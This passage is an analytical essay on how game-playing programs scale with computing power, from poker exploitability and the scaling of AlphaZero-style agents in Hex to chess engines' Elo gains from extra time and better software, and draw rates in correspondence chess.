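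Traps matter because exploiting an opponent usually means giving up some safety. A player who always throws paper wins 0.25 per game from the rock-heavy player above, but loses every game if that player switches to scissors. In the 2010 competition, a program called PULPO won the event that ranked programs by total winnings because it took more from the weak entrants, even though its exploitability of 399 was the second worst of the seven that Johanson's team measured. Chess engines built to give odds also give up some safety when they choose moves that people tend to answer badly.

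### When the bound fails

The guarantee depends on two sides having exactly opposed interests. In a game that isn't zero-sum, a player can still work out the best result they can guarantee themselves, but this no longer limits what the other side gains. The players can also hurt each other by accident. In the standard example from game theory, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Going to the same event is an equilibrium, whichever event it is, but if each goes to their own favourite, both spend the evening alone.

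With three or more players, even someone who makes no errors can lose. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, discuss a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium in which each player averages zero. But if two players agree always to choose 1, a third who chooses at random will differ from them half the time and lose 1/2 per round on average. The third player could avoid this loss by always choosing 1, but would then lose 1 per round if the pair switched to 0. No strategy guarantees the third player an average better than −1/2.

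The rules of this game are symmetric and the payoffs always add up to zero, so neither property is enough to protect a single player against two who coordinate. Ge and colleagues also proved that in some symmetric games, a player may be unable to secure an equal share even against opponents who don't coordinate, if those opponents use different fixed strategies. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) gives another reason not to rely on the zero-sum property. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who never moves and whose payoff is minus the total of the other two, but this addition makes the original players no safer.

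Without this guarantee, a player's own errors no longer limit how badly they can be beaten. But good players don't necessarily lose, and programs have reached superhuman strength at six-player poker. Equilibria are also much harder to compute with more than two players. Ganzfried knows of no exact method that can solve a three-player poker game with a five-card deck, one card each and a single round of betting.

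The bound also assumes that the rules are fixed and that the strategy accounts for every legal move. Lisý and Bowling tested a no-limit program that had complete information about its cards but had planned for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Against opponents limited to the same four actions, its exploitability was 90. When their simple opponent could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The program's designers had left out these legal bets to keep the computation manageable. If nobody can list every possible move in a contest, an exploitability figure covers only the moves that people thought to include.

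Finally, a player can rely on the bound only if someone can compute the worst case. For limit hold'em, the standard calculation would have taken ten years even at three billion positions a second. Johanson's team reduced it to 76 days of work for one processor, partly by reusing calculations across all the hands a player could hold. No-limit hold'em can have more than 10^160 decision points, and there Lisý and Bowling could compute only lower bounds on the worst case. These bounds can be far too low. Against the program with complete card information, and restricted to the same four actions, their method lost 536 per hand, although a true best response would have won 90. A test like this can prove that a player is vulnerable, but a player who passes it may still have a weakness.

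## How does strength grow with computing power when perfect play is within reach?

Exploitability limits how much an opponent can win, but the amount it does win depends on its strength, which usually grows with computing power. In small games, researchers can follow that growth from random moves to perfect play. Andy Jones did this for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using boards from 3×3 to 9×9, where existing programs can supply perfect play for comparison.

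Jones trained small versions of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A method called Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to build a tree of continuations, exploring mostly the moves that look best. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next round of searches better.

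Agents with networks of many sizes played each other, and Jones computed their Elo ratings relative to perfect play. For each amount of training compute, he took the best rating any agent reached.

### An S-shaped curve

Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, these best ratings form a curve with three parts. With very little training, agents play no better than at random, and the curve is flat. It then rises in a nearly straight line, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points. Once the agents match perfect play, it is flat again. Jones summarised how the curve changes with board size in four figures:

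- On the slope, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points.
- Each step in board size, such as from 6×6 to 7×7, multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.
- Each step multiplies the compute needed for any improvement over random play by about four.
- Each step adds about 500 points to the rating distance between random and perfect play.

These figures can't all be right. If each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven and the compute needed for the first improvement by four, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of 7/4, which adds only about 120 points at 500 points per tenfold increase in compute. The paper's appendix also puts the gap between random and perfect play on the 9×9 board at about 2,000 points, so a gap that shrank by 500 points per step would reach zero at 5×5. The coefficients of Jones's fitted curve imply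 that each step adds about 270 points to the gap and multiplies the compute needed for the first improvement by about two. These values agree with the rest of the paper, so they are probably the ones to use.

Perfect play needs more compute on larger boards, but the compute grows far more slowly than the number of possible board arrangements. From 3×3 to 9×9, the compute needed rises by a factor of 7^6, or about 118,000, while the number of ways to fill the board with black stones, white stones and empty cells rises by a factor of about 10^34. This is possible because the agents don't have to prove that their moves are optimal, and may still misplay positions that their opponents never reach.

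### What a lead in compute is worth

On the slope, a player with R times its opponent's training compute is rated 500 × log10(R) points higher. Twice the compute therefore gives a lead of about 150 points, or an expected score of 0.70. Ten times the compute gives a lead of 500 points, or an expected score of 0.95.

If both players have enough compute for perfect play, having more compute than the opponent gives no advantage. Hex is a win for the first player, so each player wins the games it starts, and both score 0.50 if each starts half the games.

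When only the stronger player has enough compute for perfect play, only the part of its compute lead up to that level raises its score. Suppose the weaker player has half the compute that perfect play requires. On this curve, an opponent with twice as much compute as the weaker player plays perfectly and scores 0.70, and so does an opponent with a million times as much. The larger opponent could score higher only by exploiting the weaker player's particular mistakes, which these agents did not try to do.

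Jones gave a simpler rule of thumb, that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of games. In his toy model of why, each player draws as many random numbers as its compute allows, and the highest number wins. A player that draws twice as many as its opponent holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Jones said the model's agreement with the Hex results might be a coincidence. The rule also implies a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, slightly below 500.

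The toy model has no plateau, but it gains one if the players draw from a finite list, because more draws stop helping once both have found the top number.

### Compute spent on training and on playing

An agent can also use more compute during the game, by searching more positions before each move. Jones found that training compute can replace playing compute. With ten times more training, an agent could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the playing compute, down to the minimum of one position per move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to Jones's results for one agent that searched 64 positions per move in training but varying numbers in play. The curve correctly predicted the benefit of searches larger than those it was fitted to.

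Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* repeated and extended the Hex experiments. Strength followed an S-shaped curve in both training and playing compute, which confirms the basic finding, but the trade-off between the two depended on how strong the agent was. Weak agents needed about 40 times more playing compute to make up for 10 times less training. For strong agents, about 13 times more playing compute could make up for 40 times less training. At perfect play, agents could no longer trade one for the other, because they needed a minimum of both. Enlarging the network alone left agents about 500 points short of perfect play, and only more search made up the difference.

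Search can matter even more in a larger game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-style chess agent that was trained in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

This trade-off also appears outside games. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared language models on a set of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (the pieces of text the models process) to reach the same score. That is close to Jones's figure, although tokens are an imperfect measure of compute because a smaller model uses less compute per token.

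### Is the slope the same in other games?

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They found the same straight line followed by a plateau, but the line was less than half as steep as in Hex. Ten times the training compute added about 220 points in both games.

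Matches against reference players also checked whether the plateau was perfect play. In Connect Four, the agents played against a program that computes the true value of each position. The largest agents came within ten Elo points of it, equivalent to a score of at least 0.486 per game, while the weakest were almost 1,200 points behind and would win about one game in a thousand. The Pentago comparison was a little weaker because the reference player made perfect moves only up to the 18th ply, using a four-terabyte database, and then relied on the best trained agent with ten times its usual search.

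Neumann and Gros could not explain why their slopes were so much lower than Jones's. Both the games and the networks differed. Jones made his networks deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also left most training settings at their default values and warned that tuning them could change the slope. The figure of 500 points per tenfold increase in computing power therefore comes from one set of experiments on Hex and shouldn't be applied to other games.

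The newest evidence comes from single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues reported experiments at Google DeepMind with Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. To get Elo ratings without opponents, they ran pairs of agents on the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. The table shows what their slopes and the earlier ones imply.

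| Game | Elo points per tenfold training compute | Expected score with a twofold lead | Expected score with a tenfold lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Any of these, if both sides play perfectly | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

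Zheng and colleagues tested whether the line predicts the results of larger experiments, which the earlier studies did not do. They fitted it to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 arithmetic operations. At 10^18 operations, the best Starpilot agents were 41 points below the prediction and the best Craftax agents were 45 points above it. At 10^19 operations, the best agents in both games were about 80 points below it.

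These shortfalls could be the first sign that gains are slowing. For agents built to the predicted best sizes, the last tenfold increase in computing power added about 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, compared with the 241 and 224 predicted by the fitted lines. With only one run size beyond 10^18, it is hard to tell a slowdown from noise or badly chosen settings. If Craftax scores are levelling off, perfect play isn't the cause, since the largest run scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark. That was more than double the previous best published result of 20.6%.

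### When larger networks play worse

*Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), an early study, reported that strength rose steadily with network size in all three games it covered, including Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) revised this finding. Oware and checkers agents improved with size up to a point, and then larger ones got worse. Oware agents with different training settings achieved higher ratings, which shows that the agents had not reached perfect play.

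Neumann and Gros propose an explanation based on Zipf's law, a pattern first noticed in language, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Positions in board games follow a similar pattern, because every game passes through the first few positions, and later positions get rarer as the possible continuations multiply.

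One theory of language models holds that a network learns skills in order of frequency and that each takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the theory predicts steady gains from larger networks. The Connect Four agents partly fit the theory. They judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common ones come early in the game and take a search program the longest to solve. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the agents chose their moves, the distribution of positions changed, and the slope of the rating curve changed with it. However, the relationship between the distribution and the slope was not the straight line that the theory predicts, and they say that a full explanation is still missing.

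Oware and checkers break the pattern because pieces leave the board. Many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, so some endings are as common as openings. The largest Oware networks became very accurate on endings but lost some of the accuracy on openings that they had gained earlier in training. The loss mattered more than the gain, because a search can work out most endings without the network but cannot easily replace good opening play. The evidence for this mechanism is clearer in Oware than in checkers.

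Zheng and colleagues found that in Craftax the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller one did better at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one was ahead again at 10^15. They suspect that agents at the middle stage were giving up fighting to learn how to enter a dungeon. Swapping one skill for another needs little extra capacity, and a smaller network can train on more play for the same compute. They conclude that there may be no single scaling law for all such games.

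### The depth of a game

The distance between random and perfect play is a property of the game, but nobody can measure it for most games. A substitute is the game's depth, the distance between a beginner and the best known player. Bill Robertie described one version, the "complexity number", for The Gammon Press. It is the number of steps from the best player down to an absolute beginner, where each player beats the next by the same set margin. Robertie put it at about 14 for chess.

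Cauwet and colleagues set the margin at a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to about 70 Elo points, and collected lower bounds for common games:

| Game | Levels, at least |
| --- | --- |
| Go, 19×19 board | 40 |
| Chess | 16 |
| Go, 9×9 board | 14 |
| Chinese chess | 14 |
| Shogi | 11 |
| *League of Legends* | 10 |
| Checkers | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 |
| *Magic: The Gathering* | 3 |
| Poker | 1 |

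The figures are rough. The table gives 9×9 Go 14 levels, based on a range of about 2,200 Elo points between a random player and the best program, but at 70 points per level that range would give 31. Some entries may define a level by a win rate higher than 60%, which would make those games look shallower than they are.

Depth also depends on what counts as one contest. A player who wins 60% of single games against an opponent wins about 75% of eleven-game matches. Counting matches instead of games turns one level into nearly three, even though the players' skill is unchanged. To compare backgammon with chess, Robertie used 25-point backgammon matches, which take about as long as a serious chess game. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* suggests a different unit, the gap between a player's half-hearted play and the same player's best effort. This gap would not change with the length of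 the contest, but nobody seems to have measured it for real games.

Comparisons within one family of games are safer. When Cauwet and colleagues had the same programs play Y, a connection game similar to Hex, on two board sizes, the range from worst to best was 885 points on the smaller board and 947 on the larger. This fits Jones's finding that the gap between bad and good play is wider on larger boards.

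On the 9×9 Hex board, the 2,000 points between random and perfect play make about 28 levels of 70 points each. The depth of 16 for chess, by contrast, covers only the range of existing players, and there may be few or many levels above the best of them.

### Games without a known perfect player

It is hard to predict from the straight part of the curve where it will end. In Connect Four it continued until the agents were almost perfect, so someone who saw only the first half of the data could not have located the plateau. Jones addressed this by using results on smaller boards to predict results on larger ones. By his rule, perfect play on an 11×11 Hex board should take about 49 times as much compute as on a 9×9 board, but checking this would require a perfect 11×11 player. Go also comes in many board sizes, but chess does not, and Cauwet and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask about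 chess on an arbitrary board.

A plateau isn't proof of perfect play either. The Oware agents stopped improving because of how they learned, although better play was possible. Without a perfect player to test against, we can't tell from the plateau alone whether an agent has reached perfect play or the limit of its training method.

When a game is drawn with perfect play, frequent draws can hide better play. Better play shows up directly in the results of Hex, which has no draws, and of Connect Four and Pentago, which the first player wins with perfect play.

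These experiments can't show how much of the slope lies above the best humans, because none of them included people and the Hex curve would look the same wherever the best humans stood on it. A Hex player halfway up the 9×9 slope would be 1,000 points below perfect play and would win about 0.3% of games against it, while a player 100 points below would win 36%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that chess engines became strong enough to beat any human long ago and may still benefit from many more orders of magnitude of compute.

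## How much does more computing power still add in chess?

Nobody has a perfect chess player to test engines against, so nobody can draw the whole curve from random play to perfection, as Jones did for Hex. But chess programs have a long record. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces it from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program could play a full game at a novice's level, to the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. Over that time, the number of positions programs searched per second grew by a factor of about 10^8, and ratings rose by about 38 Elo points a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had assumed a similar gain, 200 points per tenfold increase, when they planned the hardware they would need to beat Kasparov.

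Ed Felten applied a chart of this kind to AI in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing capacity and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten found it very plausible that designing better machines works the same way. If so, the intelligence of a machine that improved its own design would grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. That is barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

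This argument depends on treating Elo points as the natural unit of output, but the Elo scale is logarithmic. At 242 points per tenfold increase, ten times the computing power multiplies the stronger player's odds by 10^(242/400), or about four. The same chart would show exponential growth if output were measured in odds. The straight line is a real regularity, but calling it "merely linear", as Felten does, is partly a choice of units. Thompson and colleagues estimated that a program's rating grows as its computing power raised to the power 0.05, but that exponent similarly depends on the zero point of the Elo scale, which is arbitrary.

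Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings among the 31 programs in their regression. Programs with faster hardware were usually also later programs with better software, and the regression includes only computing power, so the 88% reflects both. The remaining 12% therefore doesn't capture everything that better algorithms and other factors contributed. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they say the figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

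Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that more computing power caused the improvement in results. Engineers in these fields run experiments that show it does, and the owners of the machines paid enormous sums for it. They concede that this argument is less convincing for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell and designers had less reason to check that the money was well spent. The ratings also come from games against humans until 2006 and from games between computers afterwards.

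### Doubling the time and keeping the program

Testers can measure the effect of computing power alone by having a program play a copy of itself that has more time. Ken Thompson, who worked on the chess machine Belle, ran a similar test in the late 1970s with copies of Belle that searched to different depths. The copy that looked three plies ahead scored 4 points in 20 games against the copy that looked four plies ahead. At low depths, an extra ply added about 250 rating points, or about 100 per doubling of speed. The gains began to shrink once Belle's rating passed about 2,000.

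Later testers had faster computers and could play far more games. Andreas Strangmüller, posting as fastgm, published a particularly careful series, *Doubling of time control* (2016). He played Komodo 9.3, one of the leading engines of the time, against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. He ran 3,000 games for each doubling, using 1,500 different openings and swapping colours so that neither side benefited from an easy position. The copy with more time had an advantage of 144 points at the fastest speed, and this fell with every further doubling, down to 51. The decline is too large to be explained by the margin of error, which would be about 14 points at most even if no games had been drawn.

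Hippke, who later wrote *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), slowed Stockfish 8 down to the speed of computers from before 1990. Its rating fell from 3,407 to 1,910 as its speed dropped more than 30,000-fold. Doubling the speed added about 300 points at the slowest speeds and about 30 at the fastest.

Ed Schröder, who wrote the old chess program Rebel, has run two series of tests on Stockfish. rebel13.nl's *Experiments* covers Stockfish 9 at time limits from 15 seconds to 20 minutes for 40 moves. A later page on rebel13.nl (2021) covers Stockfish 14 and its closest rival, Komodo Dragon 2.5, at one to sixteen seconds per move. The Stockfish developers have also measured the effect of small speedups, because they need to know whether making the program 1% faster is worthwhile.

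| Engine and tester | Thinking time | Games | Elo gain per doubling, from least time to most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 8 (Hippke) | 30,000-fold range, down to pre-1990 computers | 100 to 1,000 per match in a 2021 repeat | 309 at the slow end, 32 at the fast end (14 in the repeat) |
| Komodo 9.3 (Strangmüller) | 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 per move, up to 256 times that | 3,000 per match | 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59, 51 |
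| Stockfish 9 (Schröder) | 40 moves in 15 or 30 seconds, then 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 minutes, each against double | 1,000 per match, falling to 100 | 109, 94, 83, 66, 46, 52, 45 |
| Stockfish 14 (Schröder) | 1 to 16 seconds per move | 1,000 to 2,750 per speed | 37, 35, 15, 27 |
| Dragon 2.5 (Schröder) | 1 to 16 seconds per move | 1,000 to 2,750 per speed | 55, 47, 44, 34 |
| An older Stockfish (developers) | 1 minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, against 8 times that | 1,000 | 218 for three doublings, or 73 each |
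| Stockfish (developers) | speedups of a few per cent, at 10 seconds and at 1 minute per game | error of about 3 points | 2.1 and 1.4 per 1% speedup, equivalent to about 145 and 100 per doubling |

The last row converts the developers' rule into doublings for comparison, but they recommend the rule only for speedups below about 5%.

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the testers used different computers and openings, but within nearly every row the gains shrink as the time grows. The exceptions look like noise. Stockfish 14 gained 15 points from its third doubling and 27 from its fourth, but the sixteen-second version played only 1,000 games, about 250 against each of four opponents, so its result against the eight-second version has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Hippke's repeat result of 14 points came from 100 games, too few to distinguish it from zero or from 30.

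Draws made up 83% to 89% of games in Schröder's matches between neighbouring speeds of Stockfish 14. Giving this engine eight seconds per move instead of four will therefore usually make no difference to the result of a single game.

Stockfish 9 gained 70 points from searching 15 plies deep instead of 14, and about 30 from searching 25 instead of 24. According to rebel13.nl, some people in the 1990s had expected the gains to end sooner, with all games drawn once top engines searched 14 plies deep.

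One forum member fitted the Komodo series with a curve that levelled off about 860 points above the starting speed, only about 100 points above the slowest speed Strangmüller tested. That slowest speed corresponded to 3,260 on CCRL, a public engine list, so the curve put Komodo's ceiling near 3,360. By July 2018, Stockfish 9 was rated 3,381 on the same list. The curve concerned only Komodo 9.3, so Stockfish's rating doesn't refute it, but it does show that a ceiling fitted to one engine is a poor guide to the limits of chess engines in general.

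Kai Laskos, another member, had expected doublings to stop helping Komodo at about 3,700 to 3,800 on the CCRL scale, with every game drawn. Later in the *Doubling of time control* thread, in 2020, he withdrew his general claims about a limiting rating. Stockfish 12 had by then reached about 3,700 in fast games. Laskos now thought that any figure for the gain from a doubling depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

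### Self-play and differences between engines

Almost all of these experiments pit an engine against itself, which tends to exaggerate the gains. One plausible explanation is that the two copies share the same evaluation function, so the one with more time will usually find whatever the other finds and a little more. A different engine will play some good moves that even the deeper search missed. The effect can be large. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests, where Stockfish versions play each other, but only 379 points ahead on the CCRL list, where both play many different engines.

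So an extra doubling is probably worth less against varied opponents than the table suggests. Schröder calls his own ratings "imaginary" for this reason.

Engines also differ in how much they gain. rebel13.nl gives results for eleven engines on the same four doublings, and five of them show the range:

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
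| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Koivisto 6.0 | 3,400 | 80 | 57 | 53 | 47 |
| ProDeo 3.1 | 2,800 | 127 | 92 | 112 | 88 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

(The figures for Stockfish 14 differ slightly from those above because they come only from matches between neighbouring speeds.)

More time per move helps the strongest engines least, while the gains for Fruit, one of the weakest, hardly shrink as the time increases. Computers in general have therefore probably not reached a point beyond which extra search is useless. At sixteen seconds per move, Fruit still makes many mistakes that more search can correct, whereas Stockfish 14 already avoids most of them at one second.

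Strength doesn't fully explain the difference, because Stockfish 11 gained more than Koivisto at every step despite being stronger. Schröder points out that Stockfish 11 used a handwritten evaluation function, while Koivisto and the newer versions of Stockfish used neural networks. A network's evaluation may already account for features of a position that an engine with a simpler evaluation would find only by searching further. The Stockfish developers' tests fit this idea. In games of about five seconds per side, 20% more time added 38 points for Stockfish 7 and 40 for Stockfish 11, but only 25 for Stockfish 15. The drop came after Stockfish adopted a neural network in version 12.

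Rating lists show the same variation when every engine gets more time. In April 2018, the CEGT list rated engines at 40 moves in 4 minutes and at 40 moves in 20 minutes. An engine's rating rises at the longer time control only if it benefits more than its opponents do. According to rebel13.nl, Alfil 15.4 rose by 122 points, Stockfish 9 rose by 5, and Shredder 13 fell by 31. A single figure for the value of doubling computing power in chess therefore means little without the engine and time control it applies to.

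### How much came from better software?

Hippke measured software progress by how much extra computing power an old version of Stockfish needs to match a new one. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, the processors in good desktop computers became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. An eightfold speedup raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. Hippke compared this gain with the gap between the two versions, measured at 379 or 631 points depending on the source, and concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress and algorithms 50–70%.

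The division probably overstates hardware's share. The project's own tests run both versions on equal hardware, so the 631-point gap comes from software alone, and the gain from hardware is additional. Counting in doublings avoids this problem. Better software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and better hardware contributed a factor of eight, or three doublings. Software therefore supplied five of the eight doublings, or about 62% of the progress, which is still within Hippke's range. All the games were played at 30 seconds or less, and the factor of 32 might be different in slower games.

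For a longer comparison, Hippke took Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, and had it play Stockfish 13 on a modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it 941 ± 63 rating points behind. Its rating was 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium and about 2,689 on the server. So about 200 times more computing power added 274 points, while the change of program added 941. Hippke attributes 23% of the total gain to hardware and 77% to software.

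These numbers are less reliable than they seem, because the old rating comes from a Swedish list and the new one from CCRL, and the two scales may not agree. Counting in doublings gives a more even split here too, with software's share at 56%. Rebel needed about 800 times as much time per move as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, which is 9.6 doublings, compared with 7.6 for the hardware.

The 56% and 77% figures differ because late doublings add fewer Elo points than early ones, which is a good reason to distrust any single percentage. Hippke also notes that hardware can explain a smaller share of the rating gain over longer periods.

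The Rebel match also provides a rough check on the historical trend. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a 200-fold increase should add about 557 points, twice what Rebel gained. Rebel's age may explain part of the shortfall, since its programmers could not have tuned it for such fast machines. But the shortfall still suggests that much of the steady historical rise in chess strength came from software that improved alongside the hardware.

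More recent tests by the Stockfish developers compare version 17 with version 14. With openings that give one side an edge, version 17 leads by 165 rating points in 10-second games and by 164 in one-minute games. In the 10-second games, version 14 nearly closes the gap with six times as much time. In the one-minute games, it is still 46 points behind with eight times as much, and the developers estimate that it would need sixteen times as much to catch up. The same gap takes more computing power to close in longer games because each doubling of thinking time adds fewer points.

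### Stockfish since 2024

Stockfish's developers claim gains of up to 46 points for version 17 (September 2024) over version 16, up to 46 for version 18 (January 2026) over version 17, and up to 44 for version 19 (September 2026) over version 18. The last two releases therefore added up to 90 points in two years without better hardware. That is up to 45 points a year, slightly more than the historical average for hardware and software together.

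The developers also say that Stockfish 18 wins four times as many game pairs as it loses against version 17. A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours swapped, and an engine wins the pair if it scores more than one point out of two. This ratio describes the same results as the Elo gain, though it sounds more dramatic. Jouni (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, posted a test against version 17 of a version from two months before the release of Stockfish 18. The engines ran on eight processor threads, with a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. The newer version won 1,605 games, lost 1,012 and drew 2,285, for a score of 56% and a lead of 42 Elo points. It won 4.2 times as many pairs as it lost, but 61% of pairs ended level.

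NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) shows that both claims for Stockfish 19 link to results on the Stockfish project's testing site, and NCM has the equivalent links for Stockfish 18. The tests match Stockfish against its previous version, so they are prone to the same exaggeration as other self-play.

Outside testers have found smaller gains. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates each version at three time controls, with version 17 between 7 and 17 points ahead of version 16, and version 18 between 10 and 31 points ahead of version 17. In a hobbyist tournament in February 2026, SCCT (2026) rated Stockfish 18 only 3 points ahead of version 17, with an error of 5 points on each rating. Each engine played 1,176 games, and 73% of the top engines' games were draws.

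For comparison, the switch to a neural network in Stockfish 12 added between 90 and 168 points on Computer Chess Index's lists. So on independent measures, software gains are smaller than they were a few years ago, though it is hard to say by how much. Changes like the one in version 12 are rare, so a few releases without one don't establish a trend.

### Diminishing returns to what?

There is strong evidence that a fixed engine gains less from each further doubling of thinking time. Different testers found this decline in Komodo, Dragon and several versions of Stockfish, and the Komodo tests covered a 256-fold range of thinking time. Self-play inflates the gains, so it can't explain the decline. Draws explain part of it. Adam Hair reported in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the gain per doubling falls much less when the calculation excludes drawn games.

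Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that a doubling used to add about 70 points in chess, but that top engines now gain almost nothing from it. He gave no test results. The closest evidence comes from the Stockfish developers' matches between versions 14 and 17, with more than 70,000 games in each. Against version 17 with one minute per game, version 14 gained 12 points with ordinary openings when its time doubled from four minutes to eight, and 42 points with openings that give one side an edge. Blass is therefore roughly right about ordinary games at long time controls, but the extra time still improves the engine's play, and the improvement is easier to measure when fewer games are drawn.

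Like the Oware agents, a chess engine can stop gaining well short of perfect play, in its case because more search rarely fixes the mistakes it still makes. Better software can still raise its rating at a speed where more hardware adds little. Schröder drew this conclusion from his own results and suggested that, for the top engines, improving the neural network may now matter more than improving the search.

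Software improvements added 40 points per release in the project's own tests, which supports that view. The gains on outside lists were much smaller, including 3 points in SCCT's tournament, but they are harder to interpret because most of those games were draws whichever version played.

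## Do draws hide progress or mark a real ceiling?

In chess, draws mark a real ceiling and also hide progress below it. If chess is a draw with perfect play, no engine can beat an opponent that makes no losing mistakes. But ratings flatten before engines reach that level, because when nearly all of an engine's games end in draws, making fewer mistakes barely raises its rating.

### Better players draw more

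Milvang (2024) analysed 7.7 million tournament games between humans in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*. The share of draws rose from 22% when the two players' average rating was 1,800 to 40% when it was 2,400. According to *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, grandmasters rated 2,600 draw about 60% of their slow games against each other, and those rated 2,750 draw about 67%.

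A rating gap lowers these draw rates, but less than one might expect. A 2,600-rated player with White draws 45% of games against a 2,500-rated player. If the stronger player has Black, the draw rate hardly changes until the gap exceeds 100 points. Players above 2,700 also spend more time preparing their openings, so better moves during the game are not the only reason for the trend.

Draws have also become more common in top-level human chess. In the 1886 match between Wilhelm Steinitz and Johannes Zukertort, 75% of the 20 games had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches (The Spectator, *Lengthy Correspondence*, 2022).

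Engines draw even more often from the normal starting position. A poster in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* wrote that at three minutes per move, Stockfish draws most such games against any engine, and that only engines rated more than 200 points below it lose even occasionally. The poster gave no match results, but some are available from correspondence chess.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines as much as they like. Wins used to be common. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), the winner of the 32nd world championship recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. The winner of the 2009–2011 final won six of 16 games, according to *World Championship 24 Final* from the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). The winner of the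 2015–2018 final won only three of 16, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. One of the two opponents he beat apparently made a clerical error when registering a move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator found only one ordinary win in the other 120 games in the final.

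The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). All 10 wins came about because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players and 105 games. In the 2026 report, Tani (2026) noted with regret that 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all in draws.

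Across the last three finals, ordinary play has produced one win in about 300 games, with none in the roughly 183 games of the latest two. The true rate isn't necessarily zero, because a run that long without a win would still happen about 5% of the time if 1.6% of games had a winner. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

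These draws don't prove that the moves were perfect. Most players probably consult the same few engines, so both opponents may overlook the same mistake. Some players also settle for a draw early. In one game from the 33rd final (Uski, 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*), two players who both later became champions repeated moves and agreed to a draw on move 15. But others try very hard to win. Edwards spent thousands of hours on one game and still drew it.

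### How draws compress ratings

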